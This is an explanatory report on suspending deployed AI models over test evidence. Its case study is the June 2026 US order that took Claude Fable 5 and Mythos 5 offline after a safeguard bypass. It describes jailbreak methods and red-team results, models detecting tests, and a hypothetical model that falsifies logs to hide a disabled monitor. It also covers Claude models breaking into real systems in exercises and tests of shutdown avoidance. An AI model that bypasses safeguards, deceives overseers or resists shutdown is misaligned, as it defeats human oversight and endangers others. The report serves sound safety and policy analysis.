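# Suspending a Deployed AI Model on Test Evidence, Before Any Harm

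## What it means to suspend a model before it has done harm

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, test them for dangers before release, and they and others keep testing them afterwards. Sometimes a test on a model already in use shows that it can do more damage than anyone thought, that it behaves badly when it could do otherwise, or that its safeguards fail. Although nobody has been harmed, someone at the company, or in a government with the power to give orders, then has to choose between leaving the model running, changing it while it runs, and switching it off.

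Suspending a model means stopping all use of it for a time, with the intention of bringing it back once certain conditions are met. A withdrawal ends the supply with no set plan to resume it. A patch changes a model while it stays in service, for instance by adding a filter on its outputs or retraining it to refuse certain requests. The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a US order in June 2026 was a suspension. Anthropic announced it on 12 June in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the company's notice of 30 June that access would return.

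Developers have many options between patching a model and shutting it down completely. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out the range of responses in *Deployment corrections*, drawing on how cybersecurity teams respond to intrusions. A developer can block particular users, cap the number of requests, remove features or tools, forbid high-stakes uses, or shut the model down, which at the extreme means destroying it. They advise developers to fit the measure to the threat, because a shutdown does the most damage to everyone who relies on the model. Partial measures do not always work. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, attackers get past a company's filters faster than it can repair them. The company considers keeping the service open only to trusted customers, but realises that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It suspends service for everyone while it retrains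 its detection systems and tests the repair, then restores access.

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise that if they can no longer judge a model's risks acceptable, they will restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary, add protections, and reassess the risks before going on. The code has no separate word for a suspension, but in practice these steps can amount to one.

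### Capability, propensity and safeguard failure

A capability finding describes what a model can do at its best. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has two simulated computer networks. In one, called The Last Ones, it counts how many of the 32 steps of an attack a model completes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to get through both networks from end to end. Evaluators call this sort of test a dangerous-capability evaluation. It measures a model's skill but doesn't show whether the model would attack anything without being instructed to.

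A propensity evaluation addresses that other question by testing how a model tends to behave when it has the choice. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, defines unsafe propensities as tendencies that emerge without anyone explicitly teaching them and that conflict with the model's intended use or with safety standards. Its assessors tested for one of these, dishonesty, by looking for answers that contradict what the model learned in training. The Code of Practice lists more propensities, including acting without reasonable regard to the law, resisting changes to its goals and colluding with other AI systems.

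A safeguard failure is a failure of the protections around a model. For example, a model might refuse a user's request for attack code, then provide the code when the user rewords the request as a classroom exercise. An input that gets past the safeguards this way is a jailbreak. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which yield some information in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which open up a wide range of forbidden tasks at once. Finding a universal jailbreak in a safeguard test is much more serious than finding a narrow one.

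How much each of these findings matters depends on the others. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues for testing a model both with its safeguards off, to learn what it could contribute to an attack, and with them on, to learn whether an ordinary user can get that help. A broken safeguard matters little if the model has no dangerous capability, and a dangerous capability may be tolerable for a while if the safeguard holds. Bad propensities fit this scheme poorly. A model can exceed its permissions while working for an honest user, so blocking malicious customers doesn't prevent it.

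### Before harm, and before an incident

A debate about suspending a model can start with a tester's report, with misbehavior in real use that hurts no one because of luck or good supervision, or with actual harm. Laws and standards draw the lines between these events in different places, and the word "incident" often leaves unclear which of them it covers.

In the EU's AI Act a serious incident needs a result. The European Commission (2025), in draft guidance on reporting, quotes the definition: an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of a list of harms, such as a death. California's legislators went further. Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" can take four forms. Three require harm:

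- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.

The remaining form requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The legislators excluded deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

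Suppose a model doing routine programming inside the company falsifies a log to hide from its overseers that it has disabled a monitor. The company must report this within 15 days if it shows the required increase in risk. If testers had built the same situation to see whether the model would falsify the log, that clause would not require a report, even though the behaviour is the same. The exclusion presumably protects testing, since a developer that had to report every deception its testers provoked would have a reason to provoke fewer.

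Other bodies have their own terms for events that cause no harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI incident" for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential harm. It defines a hazard, as quoted by the trade association techUK, as an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", which looks broad enough to include a worrying test result. The Code of Practice uses "near miss" for a serious incident that could have happened but did not. Signatories must revise their risk assessment after a near miss or when new developments suggest that the assessment was materially wrong.

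So a rule can apply before harm and still require an incident. Pre-harm evidence means results from tests, experiments or analysis obtained before any known injury or loss from the product. It can be available earlier than evidence of misconduct in real use, but it is easier to dispute. If a model falsifies a log in a scenario that testers built, people can dispute the scenario, whereas a log falsified during routine work at least proves that the behaviour occurs outside a test.

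### Why findings arrive after release

Finding a problem after release doesn't necessarily mean that someone was careless before it. Test results depend on how hard testers work to bring out a model's abilities, which evaluators call elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues studied one part of this effort by allowing models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five sets of hard problems (a token is a word or a piece of one). That is ten to a thousand times the usual budget. They also let the models condense earlier work when space ran out and submit answers repeatedly. Scores in advanced mathematics and command-line computing kept rising well past the usual budget, while some other benchmarks gained less. Larger budgets also raised scores in separate cybersecurity tests. Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small budget can understate a new model's abilities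 by more than it understated an old one's. The researchers deliberately kept their methods simple and describe the results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, cites work by the evaluation group METR in which changing the elicitation affected results on certain tasks much more than changing the model version did. A new version would normally be tested before release, but an old model that has improved as much because someone found a better way to use it may not be retested unless someone thinks to check it.

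Software around the model has a similar effect. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that people would keep finding ways to extend released models, by connecting them to tools or arranging them into agents that plan and act over many steps. Strong models now do some of this work. In experiments in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger model wrote procedures, tools and feedback loops for a weaker one to operate within, and the weaker one improved with no change to its weights. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini gained more than the already stronger Gemini-3.5-flash. If that pattern holds for dangerous tasks, each new model on the market could make older ones better at them. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues had already asked developers to repeat their risk assessments when such information appears after release, and the Code of Practice now lists added tools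 and extra computing power during use as reasons to reopen an assessment.

Outsiders often cannot test a model properly until it is on sale. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that external evaluators working before release often have limited access, information and time. After release, anyone with an account can test the model. The Code of Practice makes late findings more likely by requiring companies that sign it to give independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The requirement does not apply if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

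*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test set typically holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so a behaviour too rare to show up in testing can still appear in use. The paper also presents a way to forecast some of these behaviours. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses has some small probability of drawing a harmful answer, and the highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries rises. When extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000, the paper's forecasts of misuse risk came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Pre-harm evidence can therefore include a forecast that a model will do something nobody has yet seen it do.

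Searching for rare behaviour directly remains hard. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing the unusual transcripts in which a model misbehaves. In its experiments, no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling the model until enough genuine examples turned up and then training on those.

Test results can also mislead when a model behaves differently under test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected until after release.

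When testers find a problem after deployment, people have already built things on the model. O'Brien and colleagues expect this dependence to deepen as more people adopt a model and use it for more sensitive work. A test result that would have delayed a launch by a month may mean cutting off a hospital's software if it comes a year later.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Suspending a deployed model requires a way to cut off access to it. This is possible with a hosted model because it runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users reach it over the internet through an app or a programming interface. If the operator stops answering requests, no one can use the model.

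The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download them and run a copy. The developer can take down the official download page, but existing copies keep working, and the developer usually doesn't know where they are. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their scheme for this reason, calling the restrictions they discuss "largely unenforceable" for such models. The same problem arises if a hosted model's weights leak, which is partly why they urge developers to keep control over access and be careful with partners who hold a copy.

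The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a score of 40.7% on a test of virology knowledge on which human experts scored 22%. How much danger this score implies is debatable, but no company or government can suspend the model over it, because its weights are public.

For open weights, then, developers have to make the decision almost entirely before release. The 2025 paper on pre- and post-mitigation testing calls open release clearly unsafe when a model shows dangerous capabilities with its safeguards off. It also cautions that tests give only a lower bound on risk, because testers cannot always draw out everything a model can do. Elicitation methods and agent software will keep improving for open models as well as hosted ones, so a developer who publishes weights has to allow for later findings.

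### False alarms and missed dangers

Whoever has the power to suspend a model can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a suspension ordered over a danger that was not real or not serious. A missed danger is a real danger from a model that stays in use because the evidence looked too weak. Bengio and colleagues call this tension in AI policy generally the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

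A suspension is easier to undo than a law, which is a reason to order one on thinner evidence. It prevents injuries if the danger is real, and it can be lifted if the alarm proves false. But lifting it does not give users back what they lost while the model was down, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries an abrupt shutdown could itself cause deaths or large financial losses. They also worry that a company that pulls its model as a precaution may lose ground to rivals who care less about safety, and that some of its customers may never return.

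For any given test, an authority can miss fewer dangerous models only by suspending more safe ones. If it suspends a model over every narrow jailbreak, it will miss few dangers of that kind but will constantly interrupt service. If it waits until someone is injured, it will raise few false alarms but will act too late to prevent that injury. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but it takes time to collect, and the authority must decide whether to keep the model running in the meantime.

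The two errors also differ in who notices them. Customers who lose a service know it the same day and know whom to blame, while the people a missed danger would hurt do not yet know they will be affected and may never have used the model. A suspension is also hard to judge afterward. If no harm follows, critics can call it a false alarm and defenders can say it worked, and only further testing of the model is likely to show who was right.

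## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The US order reached Anthropic three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials cited a way around one model's safeguards, not an injury. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Washington had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The government and Anthropic agree on most of the dates, but not on how serious the finding was or what Anthropic offered to do about it.

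### Release and the Amazon report

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. An earlier model of the same class, Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that in April Anthropic released it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. On 9 June Anthropic gave Glasswing members Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and released Fable 5 to the public with them in place. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that without safeguards people could misuse Fable 5's abilities in areas like cybersecurity to cause serious damage.

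Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers strictly enough that they also flag some harmless requests, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

Outside testers had attacked these protections before the launch. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, spent more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Xander Davies, head of the UK AI Security Institute's red team, who announced on launch day that his group had needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. With two more days of work, the group could sometimes get the model to take several malicious steps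 in a row using software tools. Anthropic disclosed at launch that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, and its *System Card* (2026) for the two models calls breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a bypass of their own. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that the finding reached the government almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the hacking skills of every leading company's models. *The whirlwind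 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

### The order of 12 June

The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the finding. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). On Friday morning Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide how to respond.

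Accounts of the next few hours conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company says the government called at 1 pm, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined three calls with senior officials. He argued that the bypass was narrow and did not carry the risk of a full jailbreak. Anthropic also told officials that other models could produce the same results. Cai and Haslett report that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

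At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person, wherever that person was (Bloomberg, 2026). Lutnick cited export-control law but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He warned of criminal and civil penalties.

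The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it shut both models off for everyone by about 10 pm. Its other models stayed available. The order allowed Americans to keep using Fable 5, but the shutdown removed it for them too, as officials had been asking Anthropic to do all day.

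### From the shutdown to the restoration

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend. The talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on guardrails nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build such guardrails.

The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, writing that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls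 on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 came back worldwide after about eighteen days offline. Mythos 5 returned at first only to a set of US organisations, while Anthropic kept negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's account of the episode, says that the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and that in the remaining cases the model may give too little information to help an attacker. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

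According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick attached conditions, writing that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The conditions concern Anthropic's future conduct and don't set a test result that the safeguards must reach.

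Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It opened a channel for researchers to report bypasses of Fable 5 and began drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

### What the bypass produced

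Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Security teams call such code a proof of concept and use it to understand and repair a flaw, but an attacker can use it as the starting point for an attack. Anthropic said on 12 June that the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were few, minor and already known.

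After the shutdown, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including GPT-5.4 and older Anthropic models as small as Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

If the comparison is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing that other models did not already provide. Those models include Fable 5's own fallback, Opus 4.8, which would have received the request if the classifier had caught it. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same code.

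The comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers drew out of the model, and someone with more time might have drawn out more by the same method. The British testers went from single answers to chains of actions in two days. But Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who spoke with technical staff involved, says in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that nobody could hand Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and have it list every security bug. He adds that Amazon did not claim otherwise, and that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks.

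The British result is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's position. The company said in its 12 June statement that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it had produced either harmless responses or minor findings that added nothing specific to Mythos. Davies had described his team's results as malicious. Both descriptions could be true if weaker models would have given the same malicious answers, but Davies did not say in his statement whether they would.

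Anthropic is the only source for several of the points in its favour, including the model-by-model comparison, the 99% figure, the opinion attributed to CAISI and the claim that by 12 June the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic had strong financial reasons to play the finding down, because investors had just valued it at $965 billion and it had filed to sell shares to the public.

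Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with its contents. Anthropic had brought her in to assess the report, so she is not fully independent, but she has a long record of running programmes for reporting software flaws, including work for the Defense Department. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also easy to check, because anyone with the report could give that model the same tasks, and Amazon and the government both had it. Officials told reporters that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, but in these accounts they cite no test in which Fable 5 succeeded and a weaker model failed.

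### The government's account

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version on X the day after the shutdown. In Nolan's summary, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei refused when the administration asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks wrote that the administration then issued the order reluctantly and wanted Fable 5 back on sale as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, contrary to its professed values.

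Other officials described the order as a last resort. One source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), another recalled the company's first position as a flat no, while a source close to Anthropic denied that the company refused to resolve the issue. The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as a refusal. An official with a 90-minute deadline would see a chief executive who asks for more time and promises nothing as refusing, though the chief executive may think he is still negotiating.

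The two sides also disagree about what the government had accepted beforehand. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to release Fable 5. An administration official says the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Both statements can be true, since Anthropic said publicly at launch that it probably could not rule out jailbreaks entirely.

Officials had a reason to treat a hole in Fable 5's safeguards as worse than the same hole in another product. The underlying model was stronger, so a bypass that reached further would unlock more capability. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market were not national security threats because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. Anthropic had helped establish that view by telling the public for months how dangerous Mythos-class models were. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*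 (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who thought a company that kept describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. The model's greater strength justified checking quickly whether the bypass reached its stronger abilities, but was not evidence that it did.

Some officials were also worried, even before Fable 5, about who had access to Mythos. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations that would get access to Mythos Preview, and the company then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan relay. Some news accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The White House says officials first threatened export controls over this a couple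 of weeks before the order. A source close to Anthropic says the company cut the firm off quickly when asked, without any threat. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

The order rested partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). It remained unclear how the White House learned of the suspected access or which group it meant. Anthropic's spokesperson said that officials never raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak and the controls with the company.

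The fullest statement on the record came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, at a hearing in the House of Representatives. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order (S&P Global, 2026). He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said it was a job for another part of the Commerce Department and named CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the rules did not require them to. If Anthropic reports CAISI's opinion correctly, CAISI came to think well of the safeguards, including the ones in place when Lutnick signed the letter.

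### Critics of the order and the quarrel behind it

On Sunday 14 June dozens of security specialists wrote to Lutnick and Cairncross, asking for the order to be reversed. Cybersecurity Dive quotes their complaint that it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Stamos organised the letter, and nearly 150 people had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that GPT-5.5, Kimi and Anthropic's older models could do what Amazon had shown, and that developers who feared punishment might remove abilities that defenders rely on. Many signatories use such tools in their work, so the order affected them directly, but they also know better than most people how useful a proof of concept is to an attacker.

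Moussouris predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. She was partly right, since the new classifier interrupts ordinary debugging more often than the old one did.

The shutdown also cut off people with no part in the dispute. Two British members of parliament said hospitals and companies in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it was shut down. Politicians in France and Britain took the episode as proof that their countries depended too heavily on American suppliers.

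Many observers doubted the government's motives because it had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it is challenging in court. Sacks had earlier called the company "woke" and accused it of exaggerating AI's dangers to win regulation that favoured it. He denied that any of this influenced the June order. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for the same administration, said he could not tell whether he was seeing a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

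### A false alarm, a reasonable pause, or something else

On 12 June officials had good reasons to worry. A company that had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and so had a motive to keep quiet, had reported a bypass within two days of the launch. The NSA agreed that the guardrails could be removed, and British testers had publicly described partial jailbreaks. If any of these methods had given the public Mythos-level hacking capabilities, a few days' delay could have been harmful, and Amodei would not promise to pause. Asking Anthropic to take Fable 5 down for a few days while experts checked was reasonable, and the company would have been wiser to agree.

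The order was harder to justify, even on what officials knew that evening. Anthropic had told them that other models could do the same things, and testers could probably have checked this in hours. Neither the officials' accounts to reporters nor Kessler's testimony suggests that anyone checked before the letter went out. Lutnick also set no condition for lifting the restrictions, so Anthropic could not tell from the letter what it had to fix or prove.

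Lutnick's order did not match the finding either. It also covered Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity safeguards for a jailbreak to bypass because Anthropic had deliberately lifted them for vetted partners. The order restricted access by nationality, although an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. When Lutnick relaxed the controls, Mythos 5 came back first, for approved American organisations, even though it was the less protected model. These choices make more sense if officials were mainly worried about foreign access to the strongest hacking model available. That is a legitimate security concern, but Amazon's test could not show that a hostile group had obtained Mythos, and the only public support for that suspicion is an anonymous source.

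By 30 June the alarm about the jailbreak looked false, in that the danger did not seem serious. That judgement relies on Anthropic's own testing, but Moussouris and Stamos reached the same view separately, and Amazon or the NSA could have refuted the comparison if it was wrong. The new classifier is not evidence of serious danger, because a developer under an export ban has reason to block a behaviour whether or not it is dangerous. The judgement would change if there were evidence that the bypass could reach Mythos-level abilities, or that attackers had used it for something weaker models could not do.

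Political hostility may have made officials quicker to act and less willing to listen. It probably doesn't explain the whole episode, because the administration lifted the order within three weeks in return for fairly mild commitments. Most likely, officials who already distrusted Anthropic's control over access to Mythos took the Amazon report as confirmation and used it to impose restrictions that some of them had wanted before Fable 5 existed. A short pause to check the bypass would have been defensible, but the public evidence does not justify the much broader order that kept Fable 5 offline for eighteen days.

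## Checking that the finding is real

The officials who restricted Fable 5 had about a day to assess another company's report of a bypass. Such reports can be wrong because the testers had a lucky run, used a version of the model that customers never see, or misread what it wrote. It makes sense to first reproduce the result, confirm that the tested version matches the one in use, and read the transcripts, since these checks take only hours. If they support the finding, testers can run the same test on other models and ask a second team to repeat the work independently.

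### Reproducing the result

A language model's output is partly random, so it can refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. To reproduce a finding, a tester needs the exact prompts and settings, any software tools the model had, and the rule for what counted as a failure. The tester also needs to know how many attempts the original team made, including those that produced no failure.

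Suppose a model misbehaved in three of 200 trials. The observed rate is 1.5%, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%. If people use the model 10 million times a day and every use resembles the test, it would misbehave between about 30,000 and 430,000 times a day.

A repeat of this test can easily find no failures. If the true failure rate is 1.5%, a second run of 200 trials has a 5% chance of showing none. If the rate is 0.5%, which also fits the first result, the chance is 37%. So a clean second run doesn't prove the first one mistaken. Pooling the two runs is better, and gives three failures in 400 trials, with an interval of roughly 0.2% to 2.2% for the failure rate.

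These figures hold only if the trials are independent and nobody picked them for their results. Two hundred attempts at one scenario mostly show how the model behaves in that scenario. If testers tried fifty scenarios and reported only the one where the model misbehaved, the rate they report will be too high, and someone should repeat the test on new scenarios written after the first result.

Reproduction can also fail because the developer changed a filter overnight, or because the people repeating the test put in less effort than those who found the problem. A developer checking an unwelcome result has some reason not to try very hard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that seven of twelve companies had committed in their safety policies to drawing out a model's full capabilities.

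A faulty test, however, may give the same result every time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. One partner had built all the exercises, and a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet when everyone thought the models were sealed off. Rerunning the exercises would have repeated the mistake.

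### Failures too rare for a small test

A model that passes every trial may still fail often in deployment. If it fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After a thousand trials without a failure, that bound is 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures a day for a model used 10 million times a day.

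A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 uses would happen about 1,000 times a day in a model used 10 million times a day. The chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 trials is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Testers would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Jones and colleagues' forecasting method avoids part of this problem. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and calculated the probability that various Claude models would respond with a specific piece of harmful text. They then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities in a small sample of queries.

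The extrapolation expresses the probability that the worst query in a sample draws the harmful answer as 10⁻ᵏ. Each time the sample grows tenfold, *k* tends to shrink by a constant proportion. In an invented example, if the probability is 10⁻⁶ for the worst of 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for the worst of 1,000, *k* has fallen by a third. Two more tenfold increases would bring *k* to about 1.8, so the worst of 100,000 queries should draw the harmful answer about 1.7% of the time.

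Across all the misuse settings, the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and these were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

Small probabilities also add up. If people send 100,000 queries and each has a one in 100,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk of a harmful answer could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

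They also tried the method on propensities. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions that cast the model in roles such as a health assistant or a sales assistant. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average. The researchers acknowledge that choosing an option on a questionnaire is very different from acting on it.

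They also suggest running the method on live traffic to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk, which is close to what someone considering a suspension wants to know. But they tested only growth in the number of queries, not changes in the kind of query. Attackers adapt, so a forecast based on past traffic could miss new jailbreaks.

OpenAI researchers have since tried a more direct approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replaying past conversations with a new model and counting how often it misbehaved. In a study of GPT-5.4, they looked at types of misbehaviour whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Agents are harder to simulate because what they do next depends on files, network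 services and earlier results, which the simulation has to imitate convincingly.

Replaying conversations can miss very rare failures. OpenAI says the simulation represents only risks above a certain frequency in current traffic, and that targeted tests can look for behaviour that almost never occurs there. The Alignment Research Center hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would fail without observing a single failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to track the structures a model acquires in training and calculate its failure rate from them. This is still a research programme, and nobody could yet use it to settle an urgent dispute about a deployed model.

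### Matching the tested version to the one in use

The public version of a model may have the same name as the tested one but a different filter, background instructions or tools, and the developer may have retrained it since the test. Someone therefore has to compare the test configuration with the one customers are using on the day of the decision.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* shows that labels describing a tested model's safeguards can be unreliable. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without making clear how often they still refused. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as running without guardrails, but the models kept refusing requests. A poor score in such a test may reflect the remaining refusals, and so understate what an attacker could get from the model after removing them.

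A result from a model tested without its safeguards may not apply to the public product. As is standard in such tests, the Claude models in the four break-ins ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, and one was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The break-ins therefore don't show that a customer could have got the released models to do the same. They are better evidence of how the models tend to behave, which filters against malicious users do little to correct.

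Some developers offer more than the ordinary chat service and let customers fine-tune a model, meaning train it further on their own data. The 2025 paper cites several studies in which researchers used this service to remove safeguards. If a developer offers fine-tuning, a result from a model without safeguards may therefore apply to some of its customers.

### Reading the transcripts

Transcripts record what the model received, what it wrote and which tools it used. Evaluators often have too many to read, so they grade them with a simple rule or another model. Jones and colleagues used such a rule in one experiment, counting an answer as useful instructions if it contained a certain keyword, such as "bleach" in questions about chlorine gas. This rule would also have counted a refusal that warned the user to be careful with bleach.

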